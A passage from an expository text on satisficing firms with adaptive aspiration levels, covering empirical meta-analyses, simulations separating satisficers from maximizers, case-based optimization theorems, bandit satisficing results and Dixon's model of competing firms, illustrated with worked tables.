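A firm far below its aspiration level may therefore do less than one slightly below it. Blettner, Kotiloglu and Lechler report in *Unfinished business* (2023) that Pino Audia and Greve have offered another explanation for weak responses to failure. Managers may interpret poor results in a way that flatters them and so see less need to act. The two explanations imply that frightened managers need security, while complacent ones need better information.

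Concern for survival can also keep a firm from reaching a better position. *Signposts for Problemistic Search* (Zeijen, Romagnoli and Marengo, 2025) gives the example of Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, after the iPhone and Android phones arrived. The company introduced a clickable screen and an app store and put more effort into software. But it was reluctant to give up its physical keyboard entirely, because it expected this to hurt performance too much. It never got back to the results it aspired to.

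Zeijen and colleagues turned this idea into a simulation. Their agents search among combinations of interdependent choices, changing only a few at a time, and judge the results against their competitors'. An agent might aspire to be among the top 10% of performers but refuse any move that would put it in the bottom 15%, below its survival point. It accepts any result in between, so it can make a change that lowers its performance somewhat and continue from there. The aspiration level influenced the agents' success more than the survival point did in the short run, but less in the long run. When the survival point was low enough, whole populations eventually found the best possible outcome.

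That last result counts against the view that a modest standard keeps search modest. Tolerating bad results along the way helped these satisficers reach the top. They also had a social aspiration level, which rose as their competitors improved, so the simulation does not show that satisficers with a fixed level would have gone as far.

### Closing the loop

The table shows how the aspiration level changes for three firms. Each firm starts with a level of 100 and closes half the gap between its level and its result each round. The first firm's results always just meet its level, the second's always exceed it by 10%, and the third's just meet it, but the firm adds a constant of 5 each round.

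| Aspiration level | Just meets it, no constant | Exceeds it by 10%, no constant | Just meets it, constant of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After 1 round | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| After 5 rounds | 100 | 127.6 | 125 |
| After 10 rounds | 100 | 162.9 | 150 |
| After 15 rounds | 100 | 207.9 | 175 |
| After 20 rounds | 100 | 265.3 | 200 |

A firm that just meets its aspiration level has no gap to close, so its level stays the same. A firm that overshoots by 10% each round raises its level by half the gap, or 5% a round, which doubles the level in about 14 rounds. Adding a constant of 5 each round doubles a level of 100 in 20 rounds. When performance was fixed at 120, the same constant raised the level to 130 and no further. Here the level can keep rising because the firm's performance rises with it.

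The two rising levels depend on very different behavior. After one round, the overshooting firm has a level of 105 and a last result of 110. Because it already exceeds its new level, it has no reason to begin a problemistic search, yet its next result in the table is 115.5. That improvement must come from another source, such as a growing market or experiments funded from slack. If the firm keeps repeating its result of 110, its level rises toward 110 but no further.

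With the constant, each new aspiration level is 5 above the last result. The firm therefore faces a shortfall every round, and problemistic search can produce the improvement.

A satisficer can easily overshoot without trying, because the first option that is good enough will often be somewhat better than she needed. If the manager of the printing shop is $9,000 short of her target and the first suitable contract brings in $15,000, the shop ends up $6,000 above it. To overshoot every round, though, she would have to keep finding contracts larger than she needed, even as her target rose.

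Both rising columns depend on better results remaining attainable. Suppose that no firm in this market can achieve more than 150. The overshooting firm's level then approaches 150 and stays there, and the firm is satisfied. With the constant, the level settles at 160, so that firm falls 10 short every round and keeps searching for an improvement it cannot achieve.

### What firms do on each side of the level

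Real firms respond to shortfalls, but only weakly on average. *Unfinished business*, a meta-analysis by Blettner and colleagues, combines 205 studies with 516 effect sizes and almost 3.4 million yearly observations of firms. The responses include research spending, risk taking and strategic change. Below the aspiration level, the average correlation between performance and response was −0.076, so firms responded more as their results got worse. Above the level, there was no significant relationship (p = 0.237).

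A correlation of −0.076 corresponds to about 0.6% of the variation in what firms do. The correlation may be this small partly because most researchers calculate the aspiration level instead of observing it, and errors in that calculation tend to weaken the correlation. The average also combines very different actions. A firm that responds to a bad year by cutting costs will look unresponsive in a study of research spending.

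Blettner and colleagues also used the sign of each study's coefficient to divide the results above the level into increases, with an average correlation of 0.087, and decreases, with an average of −0.077. Both averages differ significantly from zero, but this is not very informative, because averaging only the positive or only the negative results would give a nonzero number even if the true effect were zero everywhere.

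A similar problem affects their findings about chief executives. Studies that included a chief executive's experience in the job found a weaker response to shortfalls (−0.059) than studies that left it out (−0.110). Blettner and colleagues took this as support for the idea that experienced executives become overconfident, but the studies that recorded experience didn't necessarily have more experienced executives in them.

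Earlier meta-analyses also found that results depend heavily on circumstances. Kotiloglu, Chen and Lechler (2021), in *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, reviewed 113 studies and suggested that many of the conflicts among them disappear when one distinguishes between kinds of feedback, action and setting. Blettner and colleagues describe their own averages as consistent with that review. Verver, van Zelst and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback*, combined 263 effect sizes from 156 studies and found average effects from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on factors such as the firm's age, its form of ownership and whether it compared itself with its own past or with other firms.

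Curved responses may explain some of the disagreement. Michal Jirásek (2019) studied research spending at listed German industrial firms from 2001 to 2015. Below the aspiration level, research intensity followed an inverted U, highest at moderate shortfalls and lower at severe ones. Above it, research intensity followed a U, falling after a modest success and rising again after a large one. Managers who start to worry about survival would produce the pattern below the level, and slack would produce the pattern above it. Fitting one straight line on each side of the level could easily miss both curves.

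This evidence gives only limited support to either way of raising the level. For the constant to keep raising it, firms must respond to small shortfalls and then succeed. On average they respond, but weakly, and the correlations cover what firms tried, not whether it worked. For the overshoot to continue, firms must keep improving when they are already satisfied. The average relationship above the level suggests that success does not reliably stop them or spur them on.

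Little is known about what a firm does between falling short of its target and getting its next result. Hart Posen and colleagues wrote in a 2018 review that research on problemistic search "has largely blackboxed the search process itself" (quoted in Zeijen and colleagues). One reason is that a study of real firms can record what a firm chose but not what it would have found by searching elsewhere. Simulations can supply that comparison, but researchers have to assume how firms search.

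### Maximizers who look like satisficers

A more fundamental objection to the theory behind all these studies is that firms that change after bad results and stay put after good ones may not be satisficing. Sakhartov and Folta (2013), in *Rationalizing Organizational Change*, made this point by simulating firms that only maximize and applying the standard tests for satisficing to them.

Each run of the simulation had 100 agents, 30 periods and five strategies. Each strategy produced an income that varied randomly over time, and the agents who chose it shared that income equally. After a random start, each agent looked at all past incomes under every strategy, estimated how likely different incomes were, and chose the strategy with the highest expected utility after accounting for the cost of switching. Some agents were averse to risk and others sought it, but none had an aspiration level.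 The 200 runs produced 600,000 observations.

Sakhartov and Folta then calculated aspiration levels for these agents anyway, using their past incomes and the average income of similar agents, as researchers do for real firms. They first repeated the tests that Lant, and Mezias and colleagues, had used on sales targets, replacing the target with each agent's expected income. The coefficients on the old level, the attainment discrepancy and the comparison with others all had the same signs as in the original studies.

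The sales targets in those studies could have been forecasts, which a team would also revise after each result. The regression constant was also positive for the simulated maximizers, which had no optimism. A positive constant alone therefore does not show that people set their standards above their results, which weakens the case for an upward push.

Lant had considered this possibility, and her model outperformed a rival model that assumed rational expectations. Sakhartov and Folta objected that the rival model didn't let people revise their expectations based on past errors, as a sensible maximizer would. Lant had also estimated the targets for a team's two brands separately, while a maximizing team would have set them together.

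A more demanding test came from Greve's 1998 study of American radio stations, which related changes of format to a station's performance. Greve predicted that a station would become less likely to change format as its performance improved, and that this effect would be stronger above the aspiration level than below it. The simulated maximizers, with a change of strategy in place of a change of format, showed the same pattern:

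| Effect of better performance on the chance of change | Radio stations | Simulated maximizers |
|---|---|---|
| Above the historical level | −0.168 | −11.211 |
| Below the historical level | −0.054 | −9.971 |
| Above the social level | −0.187 | −0.968 |
| Below the social level | −0.048 | −0.785 |

The historical level comes from a firm's own past results and the social level from those of comparable firms. For a radio station above its historical level, each unit of performance lowered the odds of a format change by about 15% (a coefficient of −0.168). Below that level, the reduction was about 5% per unit. The simulated figures are much larger because incomes in the simulation are small numbers, so only the signs and the order are comparable between the columns.

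Maximizers and satisficers behave similarly because good results lead both to keep a strategy and bad results can lead both to change it. A maximizer expects more from a strategy after it does well and less after it does badly, when another may look better. A satisficer responds to whether the result meets his aspiration level. The maximizer's expectation and the satisficer's level both come from past results, so they tend to move together. In the simulation, the agents' expectations had a correlation of 0.33 with their calculated historical levels and 0.19 with their social ones.

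The objection is somewhat weaker than this comparison suggests. Sakhartov and Folta also tried 14 different weights for the latest result in the historical level, and the maximizers did not satisfy all of Greve's predictions at once with any of them. This is hard to reconcile with the table above, where the coefficients all have the predicted signs and order, unless the later count also required the differences to be statistically significant. Either way, the maximizers passed the looser tests much more easily than they met the full set of predictions.

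### Putting both explanations in the same test

The way to separate the two is to measure what a maximizer would care about and a satisficer would ignore, namely how good the alternatives are. Sakhartov and Folta proposed calculating the opportunity cost of staying put:

Opportunity cost = expected wealth under the best alternative − expected wealth under the current strategy

A maximizer changes whenever the opportunity cost of staying put is positive, while a satisficer who has met his aspiration level stays put even if an alternative would do better. To estimate this opportunity cost, a researcher could estimate the expected audience for each format a radio station might adopt, or the expected payoff from each purchase an acquiring firm might make. The researcher would then include the opportunity cost in the same regression as the aspiration levels.

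They tried this on maximizers, on satisficers and on a population of 60% satisficers and 40% maximizers. To check how well each explanation held up under different assumptions, they repeated the test of Greve's predictions with each of the 14 weights and, in a second check, let agents differ in how strongly they responded to wealth.

| Result | Maximizers | Satisficers | 60% satisficers, 40% maximizers |
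|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on positive opportunity cost | 25.014 | 0.011 (not significant) | −0.009 (not significant) |
| Weights at which all of Greve's predictions held | 0 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Average response to expected wealth | 1,997.9 | −0.9 | 12.9 |

The opportunity cost distinguished the pure populations well but failed to detect the maximizers in the mixed one. The average response to expected wealth did detect them. Vuong's test fits a separate model for each theory and compares how close each is to the process that generated the data. It correctly identified the dominant behavior in all three populations, but it cannot rule out that some members of a population follow the other theory.

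Even with the opportunity cost included, the maximizers' results appeared to depend on their historical aspiration levels, with highly significant coefficients of −16.087 above the level and −17.499 below it. Sakhartov and Folta considered the false evidence of satisficing completely removed, because the effect was no longer stronger above the level and the coefficients for the social level had turned positive. But a researcher who looked only for a negative effect of performance relative to the firm's own past would still have wrongly concluded that these agents had aspiration levels.

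The satisficers in this exercise were also unusually easy to recognize, because Sakhartov and Folta generated their behavior from the same equation that the test then fitted and made them switch strategies at random when dissatisfied. Real managers choose more carefully among the options they find. Dissatisfied satisficers may well move to better alternatives more often than to worse ones, and opportunity cost would then partly predict their behavior too.

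None of this shows that real firms maximize. The simulated agents remembered every income under every strategy and used them to calculate expected utilities, a kind of computation Simon doubted people perform. Wall cites a 2011 experiment by Andrew Caplin and colleagues that gave considerable support to satisficing, the idea that people examine options one at a time and stop when they find a satisfactory one. But the experiment studied individuals in a laboratory, and a company's board may decide differently.

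The finding that firms change more after poor results is a useful description, whatever the reason for it. But it doesn't show by itself that a firm that changes little is satisfied with its results. Suppose the printing shop earns $80,000, the manager's standard is $75,000, and she has changed nothing for three years. If she is satisficing, she may turn down a profitable contract from the hospital because the shop is already doing well. But she may instead be maximizing and have changed nothing only because she had no better option, in which case she will accept the contract as soon as the hospital offers it.

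## When a satisficer with a moving target ends up choosing the best option

Simon thought that satisficing with an adapting aspiration level might be equivalent to optimal choice in the long run, but he didn't prove it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, proved a version of this for a decision maker who faces the same choice repeatedly. The decision maker only remembers each option's past payoffs and compares them with its aspiration level. It doesn't know the payoffs in advance, plan for the long term or deliberately experiment. If the aspiration level adjusts in the right way, it eventually chooses the best option almost every time.

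This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect a satisficer to become a maximizer. But it depends on the aspiration level being pushed upward or starting very high, and it concerns which option a firm chooses, not how large the firm becomes.

### The score and the updating rules

The setting is a standard problem called the multi-armed bandit. In each period, a firm picks one option from a fixed menu and sees only what that option pays. Payoffs can vary at random, but each option's odds never change.

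The firm gives every option a score, which adds up all its past results after subtracting the current aspiration level from each:

U<sub>i</sub> = K<sub>i</sub>(X<sub>i</sub> − H)

K<sub>i</sub> is the number of times the firm has chosen option i, X<sub>i</sub> is the option's average payoff so far, and H is the current aspiration level. An untried option has a score of 0. The firm chooses the option with the highest score and breaks ties arbitrarily.

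If an option the firm has tried averages more than H, its score is positive and higher than that of any untried option, so the firm chooses an option it has already tried. If every option it has tried averages less than H, their scores are all negative and the firm tries a new one.

Because the score is a sum, it also depends on how often the firm has used an option. Each use raises the score if the payoff is above the aspiration level, which produces habits, and lowers it if the payoff is below, so the firm moves on even from its best option. Gilboa and Schmeidler compare moving on in this way to someone who recommends the best restaurant in town to a visitor but eats elsewhere himself because he was there yesterday.

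The visitor's question is about averages, and so is the rule for updating the level. Under the "realistic" rule, the new level is a weighted average of the old level and the best average payoff of any option tried so far:

H<sub>t</sub> = αH<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − α)X<sub>max</sub>

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Cyert and March's rule uses the firm's latest result, whereas this one uses the record of its best option, so a single bad year affects the aspiration level much less.

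An "ambitious" firm can be ambitious in two ways. It may start with a very high level. Or it may occasionally replace the realistic rule with an upward push:

H<sub>t</sub> = X<sub>max</sub> + h

Here h is a fixed positive amount. The pushes never stop, but they become so rare that their share of all periods approaches zero. One possible source is the optimism Lant measured in her simulated companies, although her constant applied in every period.

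### Options paying 4, 7 and 10

Suppose a firm can choose among three options that always pay 4, 7 and 10. Its aspiration level starts at 2, and it happens to try the option paying 4 first. With α = 0.5, the realistic rule raises the level to 3, then 3.5, then 3.75. The level approaches 4 but never reaches it, so the option's score stays positive and the firm never tries the other two, even though its aspiration level has almost doubled.

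Now suppose the firm raises its level to 1 above its best average in periods 5, 10, 20, 40 and so on. The table shows its choices, assuming it happens to try the option paying 7 before the one paying 10.

| Period | Level | Score of the 4 | Score of the 7 | Score of the 10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 (push) | 5 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | −8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
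| 10 (push) | 8 | −16 | −5 | 0 | 10 |
| 11 | 9 | −20 | −10 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 (push) | 11 | −28 | −20 | −10 | 10 |
| 40 (push) | 11 | −28 | −20 | −30 | 7 |
| 41 | 10.5 | −26 | −21 | −15 | 10 |

The first push makes 4 unsatisfactory, and the second makes 7 unsatisfactory. Smaller pushes would also work, since an aspiration level of just 4.01 would have given the first option a negative score and made the firm switch to an untried one.

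In period 40, the firm leaves its best option, the 10. It has chosen the 10 in thirty periods by then, so a shortfall of 1 per use adds up to more than the shortfalls of the 7, which it has used only five times. It returns to the 10 in the next period because its aspiration level has come down. In period 160, it tries the 4 again. These lapses continue forever, but they take up a shrinking share of the firm's time. The firm chooses the 10 in 147 of the first 162 periods, or about 91%.

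### The two theorems

Random payoffs make the problem harder, because a good option can do badly at first. The theorems cover this case for any finite menu in which each option's payoff has a finite mean and variance. Both say that the share of periods in which the firm chooses an option with the highest expected payoff approaches 1, but on different conditions:

1. A firm that updates realistically and starts with a high enough level reaches this outcome with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. How high is high enough depends on the payoffs and on the probability required.
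2. A firm that updates realistically except for upward pushes, which never end but become ever rarer, reaches it with probability 1, whatever its starting level and whatever the payoffs.

The example without randomness illustrates the first theorem in three trials. If the firm starts with a level of 12 and tries the 4, its level falls to 8. It then tries the 7, and its level falls to 7.5, which is still above 7, so it tries the 10 and stays there. A starting level of 9 would have been too low. The level would have fallen to 6.5 after the first trial and risen to 6.75 after the second, and the firm would have settled on the 7.

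With random payoffs, the aspiration level has to stay high until the firm has tried every option often enough to learn its average, which favors slow updating. Suppose that the three options' payoffs lie between 0 and 20 and that ten trials of each are enough. The formula in Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof gives a starting level of about 73 when updating is slow (α = 0.99) and roughly 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> when it is faster (α = 0.5). The formula gives only a level that is sure to work, so a lower start may well be enough in practice, but a firm that updates quickly still needs to start much higher than one that updates slowly.

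The second theorem is more general because nobody has to know in advance how high to aim. Gilboa and Schmeidler conclude from the comparison that "it is more important not to lose hope than to have great expectations".

The first theorem also requires the firm to re-evaluate old results whenever its level changes. Suppose a manager with a starting level of 100 tries a contract that pays 10 and scores it at −90. If she never revises that score, she might never try the contract again, even after learning that nothing else pays as much. The second theorem holds without this re-evaluation, because the pushes keep making every other option look unsatisfactory too.

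### Why neither property is enough

When a firm updates its aspiration level realistically but without ambition, the outcome depends on luck. The firm that began with a level of 2 would also have stayed with the 7 or the 10 if it had tried one of them first.

Ambition without realistic updating has the opposite defect. If the level stays above every payoff, all the scores are negative and the firm keeps switching. It uses each option in inverse proportion to its shortfall. In the example, a fixed level leads to these long-run shares:

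| Fixed level | Share of the 4 | Share of the 7 | Share of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 18% | 72% |
| 20 | 26% | 32% | 42% |
| 100 | 32% | 33% | 34% |

The further the aspiration level is above the best payoff, the closer the firm comes to choosing at random. A positive constant in the updating rule can keep the level above the best payoff permanently. If it holds the level at 11, for example, the firm is never satisfied and keeps choosing one of the worse options in 28% of periods. To maximize, the firm has to be satisfied in most periods.

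### What the theorems assume

Both theorems assume a stable environment. In the example, the firm has used its best option 147 times by period 162. If that option began to pay only 5, its average payoff would still be above 7 after another 200 uses, well above what the option then paid. Rivals who adapt to the firm's choices could cause such a change.

*Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* reports a similar weakness in human subjects. In laboratory bandit experiments, people assigned a high aspiration level stuck to the best option more than people assigned a moderate level, and they tried fewer alternatives when they did explore. This helped them while payoffs were stable, but they recovered more slowly after a shock changed which options were best.

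The proposed explanation is that people sort results into successes and failures. Suppose one option pays between 0.5 and 1.5 and another between 0 and 1, with every amount in the range equally likely. With an aspiration level of 1, the better option succeeds half the time and the worse one never does, so a single success identifies the better one. With a level of 0.75, the success rates are 75% and 25%, and telling the options apart usually takes longer. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, a high level leads to more experimentation because the score depends on how far each result falls short. Ambition may therefore widen or narrow a firm's search, depending on whether its managers consider the size of a shortfall or only whether one occurred.

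The model also assumes that when the firm tries an option, it loses only the extra payoff a better option would have given, whereas a printing shop that tries a new line of work may have to buy a machine and train its staff. If one of the options can ruin the firm, the behavior the second theorem relies on is harmful. The pushes make the firm try every option infinitely often, so an option with a fixed chance of causing bankruptcy at each trial is certain to do so eventually. A firm that refuses to try such an option is safer, but it no longer meets the theorem's conditions.

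The theorems also give no estimate of how long this takes. Suppose a firm has twenty options, each somewhat better than the last, and happens to try them in ascending order, one after each push. If it pushes in periods 5, 10, 20, 40 and so on, it reaches the best option in period 1,310,720. If it pushes in periods 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on, it gets there in period 400. Both schedules satisfy the theorem, but a firm that makes one such choice a year probably wouldn't survive long enough to reach the best option under either.

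In *Satisficing*, Bendor, Kumar and Siegel found that satisficing can lead to optimal long-run behavior in one class of problems, but to sensible, suboptimal behavior in the rest.

### When similar options inform one another

In the basic model, experience with one option reveals nothing about any other, which is often unrealistic. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out in *Act Similarity in CBDT* that, under this assumption, someone choosing a house would be as likely to buy in an unknown neighborhood as in one she knows. In practice, a seller who has charged $20 for something has a good idea of what would happen at $20.01. In their 1996 article, Gilboa and Schmeidler expected a result like the one in that article to hold for such choices too, as long as similar options have similar payoffs.

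Guerdjikova (2008), in *Case-based learning with different similarity functions*, used Gilboa and Schmeidler's updating rule but let results with one option count toward the scores of similar options. She showed that the firm then generally doesn't end up choosing the best option. If the similarity function is concave, it ends up choosing only corner options, those at the ends of the range. An earlier version, *A note on case-based optimization with a non-degenerate similarity function* (2004), specifies that the firm chooses the best corner.

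The way scores are calculated may explain why. Suppose the printing shop can charge anything from $10 to $30 for a set of cards, and the similarity between two prices falls in a straight line from 1 when they are the same to 0 when they are $20 apart. The manager charges $20 and falls short of her aspiration level by 5. The score of $20 is now −5, and because a disappointing result also lowers the scores of similar prices, $19 and $21 each get −4.75. The prices furthest away, $10 and $30, get only −2.5, so she tries one of them next. As long as every result disappoints her, one end of the range always has the highest score, so she may never find the best price if it is, say, $18.

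Guerdjikova restored the optimality result by changing the aspiration rule and giving the similarity function convex regions. With a convex function, similarity drops steeply near the option tried and flattens further away, so a bad result at $20 counts heavily only against prices very close to $20. If the function is convex enough, the firm gets as close to the best option as one likes.

Grouping options can also hide the best one. *Coarse Q-learning* (Jehiel and Satpathy, 2024) proposes a learning model in which a decision maker pools the results of similar options and values the whole group, and so can't tell the best option in a group from the rest. It is probably normal for a firm to judge "wedding work" or "hospital contracts" as a category, so even frequent upward pushes may not lead it to the best contract.

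### A fixed level that only the best option meets

A satisficer can also behave like a maximizer with a fixed aspiration level. In the 4, 7, 10 example, only the 10 meets a fixed level of 8.5. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) studies this case with options whose payoffs are either 1 or 0. An option's score is the number of times the agent has used it, multiplied by the difference between its average payoff and the aspiration level. This is the score from *Case-Based Optimization*, but with a fixed level.

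They first proved that if at least one option is truly above the level, the agent eventually chooses only such options, though it need not prefer the better ones. Suppose the level is 0.3 and the agent has used one option seven times with an average of 0.4 and another twice with an average of 0.6. The scores are 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the agent keeps the worse option because it has used that option more often.

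Tamatsukuri and Takahashi set the aspiration level halfway between the highest and second-highest success probabilities, so only the best option is good enough and satisficing becomes the same as optimizing. They measured performance by regret, the expected total loss compared with choosing the best option from the start. When the payoffs aren't known in advance, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trials. They found that regret stays below a fixed limit when the level is set halfway. They acknowledge that their proof uses approximations, so the exact limit may be inaccurate, but their simulations supported it.

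The agent does better because the level gives it information. Whoever sets the level must already know roughly where the two best payoffs lie. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) also separates cases by whether the threshold is above the second-best average payoff. If it is, and the agent wants to be certain of meeting it, the problem is a standard bandit problem, and an agent without that knowledge of the payoffs again faces logarithmic regret. If it isn't, and the agent accepts some chance of being wrong, its losses relative to the threshold can stay bounded.

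An owner can therefore require a manager to maximize without intending to. If the printing shop's best line of work would earn $62,000 a year and its second-best $55,000, only the best line meets a target of $60,000, so the manager has to choose it. If three lines would earn more than $60,000, she can meet the same target with whichever she finds first.

Even a firm with a modest fixed level should keep comparing its results with that level, so that it can resume its search if a choice turns out to be worse than it looked. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) notes that an agent that tests the options for a while and then commits permanently to one always has some chance of having picked an unsatisfactory option, in which case it falls short in every later period.

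### Levels that no option can reach

*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) examines what the same scoring rule does when the aspiration level is above every option's expected payoff. Each use of an option changes its score, on average, by its expected payoff minus the level. With the level this high, the change is negative even for the best option, so the agent keeps abandoning it.

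They also showed that the rule ranks options as if the agent estimated each one's payoff by

(1 − ρ<sub>i</sub>)S + ρ<sub>i</sub>X<sub>i</sub>

where S is the level and ρ<sub>i</sub> is the option's share of all trials so far. The less the agent uses an option, the closer its estimate moves to the level. In one simulation, two options paid off with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the level was 0.6. The agent alternated between them for 100 trials and then dropped the worse one, whose estimate gradually rose back to about 0.6. The agent had lost no data, but the old results carried less and less weight.

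This explains the strange choice in period 160 of the earlier example. With the aspiration level at 11, the firm rates the 4 at 10.82, the 7 at 10.80 and the 10 at 10.08, because it has used the 10 far more than the others. A firm with impossible standards may likewise return to a business it gave up years ago because it has had little recent chance to be disappointed there.

Shinriki and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations with eight options, whose success probabilities they drew at random between 0 and 1, and an initial aspiration level of 1. Agents that kept this level accumulated regret at a constant rate. Other agents calculated an upper limit and used it as their level whenever it was below 1. This limit lay above the best average so far and moved toward that average as evidence accumulated that the other options were worse. These agents had lower regret than both the fixed-level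 agents and SAT-UCB<sup>+</sup>, a competing satisficing algorithm.

The adjusted level can never exceed the original one, so this rule corrects a level that is too high without causing upward drift. But the evidence for the rule comes only from simulations, because the proof of limited regret assumes a fixed level.

Regret is also an odd standard for a satisficer. A firm with an aspiration level of 5 that settles on an option paying 7 may earn 3 less per period than the best option would pay, so its regret grows without limit even though it always meets its aspiration level. Another measure counts only shortfalls below that level, but Shinriki and colleagues chose ordinary regret to compare satisficing methods with optimizing ones. An agent with low regret has come close to maximizing, which its owner may not have wanted.

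### A menu that keeps growing

Choosing the best option from a fixed menu is different from growing without end. In the 4, 7, 10 example, the firm's aspiration level never rises above 11 and stays close to 10 nearly all the time. Three of the four signs of drift are present: the level rises after success, search continues, and choices converge on the best option. But the firm's results stop improving once it has found that option.

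If better options keep appearing, the level can rise forever. Suppose that after each push the firm finds an option that pays 3 more than its current one. With pushes in periods 5, 10, 20, 40 and so on, the firm earns 22 after the push in period 160 and 58 after a million periods. With pushes in periods 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on, it earns 37 by period 160 and 3,001 after a million periods. In both cases the firm never reaches a final level, but it improves more and more slowly because the pushes become rarer. Without any pushes, the firm would stay with its first option even if new options appeared every day.

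A supply of new options that are no better can do more harm. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that with infinitely many options and a high aspiration level, their decision maker keeps trying new ones indefinitely. Raising the level once is enough to start this. Suppose the firm has settled on the option that pays 10 and raises its level to 11. The level then falls to 10.5, 10.25 and so on but never reaches 10, so that option's score stays slightly negative while every untried option still has a score of 0. The firm goes back to the option that pays 10 if it runs out of new ones, but if the supply is unlimited it never does, even if every new option it tries pays 1.

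A real manager would probably ignore a gap of a cent, and then, seven periods after the push, the firm would go back to the 10. How often new options appear also matters, because a firm that receives a new proposal every week always has something untested to turn to when its results seem slightly inadequate. If it discovered only one new line of work a decade, it could try that and return to its old business.

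A firm's payoff can rise forever without the firm getting larger. The printing shop could move from invitations to art prints to banknote designs, earning more each time with the same six employees. It would have to grow only if the better-paying work required more staff, more machines or more customers.

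## What happens when satisficing firms compete and compare themselves

A firm with a fixed set of options can learn what each one pays by trying it often enough. When rivals also adapt, the payoffs change while the firm is learning. Suppose a town has two printing shops, and each either keeps its prices up or undercuts the other. The table gives their profits in arbitrary units, with the row shop's profit first.

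| | Rival keeps prices up | Rival undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop keeps prices up** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Shop undercuts** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Undercutting earns a shop more whatever its rival does, so two maximizers who meet once both undercut and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 2 each. If they meet repeatedly, a shop that earned 3 last month may earn only 1 this month because its rival has responded. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorems assume stable odds, so they don't cover this case. The best option is also no longer obvious, because undercutting is best for one shop on its own but high prices are best for the two together.

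### Keeping up with the average firm

Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, modeled an economy with many markets of this kind, each with the same two firms in every period. All firms share an aspiration level, which in the long run is at least the average profit in the whole economy. A firm repeats its last action if its profit reaches that level. Otherwise, it experiments by picking an action partly at random, and may pick the one it already uses.

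Dixon justified this level by pressure from the capital market. A company that earns less than the average for a long time risks bankruptcy, a takeover or the dismissal of its managers. He exempted nonprofits and owner-managed firms, so the argument applies mainly to large public companies.

If the aspiration level equals the average profit, the payoffs above put it between 1 and 2 unless every market is in the same state. When both shops in a market keep prices up, they earn 2 each and change nothing. When both undercut, they earn 1 each and both experiment. When only one undercuts, it earns 3 and is satisfied, while the other earns 0 and experiments.

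If experimenting shops choose either action with equal probability, then each period a quarter of the markets where both shops undercut move to high prices, and half become mixed. Half of the mixed markets become markets where both undercut. Markets with high prices keep them. The next table shows how the shares change when few markets start with high prices.

| Period | Both keep prices up | Mixed | Both undercut | Average profit |
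|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 30% | 60% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 25% | 45% | 30% | 1.48 |
| 3 | 40% | 34% | 26% | 1.57 |
| 5 | 52% | 27% | 21% | 1.66 |
| 10 | 73% | 15% | 12% | 1.81 |
| 25 | 95% | 3% | 2% | 1.97 |

Dixon proved that under his assumptions the share of markets where firms earn the highest joint profit approaches 100%, whatever exact rule the firms use to experiment. The firms need not communicate or even know that they have a rival. Two shops that undercut each other are dissatisfied only because shops in other towns earn more.

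The aspiration level rises during this process until it reaches 2. Each shop could then earn 3 by undercutting its rival, and a maximizer would do so if it expected the rival not to respond. Dixon's firms don't undercut because they are satisfied with 2. Each pair has maximized its joint profit even though each firm is still satisficing.

Dixon also simulated firms that choose among 21 levels of output, in a market where the price falls as total output rises. Average profit climbed to the joint maximum of 0.125 per firm, but with sudden drops. Early on, many markets settled at the Cournot–Nash outcome, where neither firm can gain by changing its output alone and each earns about 0.111. Whenever average profit rose above what a common pair of outputs earned, all the firms in markets with that pair began to experiment at once, and most of them ended up with a less profitable pair. Two experimenting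 firms had a 1 in 441 chance of finding the best pair in any period.

### Assumptions the result needs

If the firms aimed for the highest profit any firm had ever made, which is 3 in the example, the two firms in a market could never both be satisfied. With random experiments, the average profit would then settle at about 1.38. Dixon therefore capped the aspiration level at the most that both firms in a market can earn at the same time. With a higher level, these firms would earn less than they would with a modest one.

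Dixon's result also requires that dissatisfied firms might try any action. If they always chose the best reply to their rival's last action, they would always undercut. From the starting point in the table, 10% of markets would stay at high prices and the other 90% would end up with both firms undercutting. Each firm in those 90% would earn 1, below the average of 1.1, so it would stay dissatisfied but never try the high price. A small fixed chance of choosing the other action is enough to restore the result.

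Another condition is that no unequal outcome gives a higher joint profit than the best equal one. If an undercutter earned 6 instead of 3, a mixed market would average 3 per firm, more than the 2 that high prices bring. With random experiments, the economy would then settle with 50% of markets mixed, 37.5% undercutting and 12.5% at high prices, and individual markets would keep moving among the three states. (Dixon printed the first two shares the other way round, but only this order yields the average of 2.125 that he gave.)

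The process can also get stuck at a low average. Suppose a shop loses 3, instead of earning nothing, when its rival undercuts it, so that markets where only one shop undercuts average zero. If no market starts with both shops charging high prices, the average never exceeds 1. Two undercutting shops are then content with their 1 each, and every market ends up with both shops undercutting. Any positive share of high-price markets at the start would eventually raise the average above 1 and make these shops dissatisfied.

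Unequal firms are a more practical difficulty. Suppose one shop in each town is less efficient and always earns 0.5 less than its rival would in the same position. At high prices it earns 1.5, while the average is 1.75. Because this is below average, the shop keeps experimenting and disturbs the high prices that suit its rival. Dixon showed that high prices can last if inefficient firms accept a level 0.5 below the average, but with that allowance some starting points lead to undercutting instead. Firms in real industries are rarely equal, so complete convergence is probably the least realistic part of the theory.

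### Comparison within a single market

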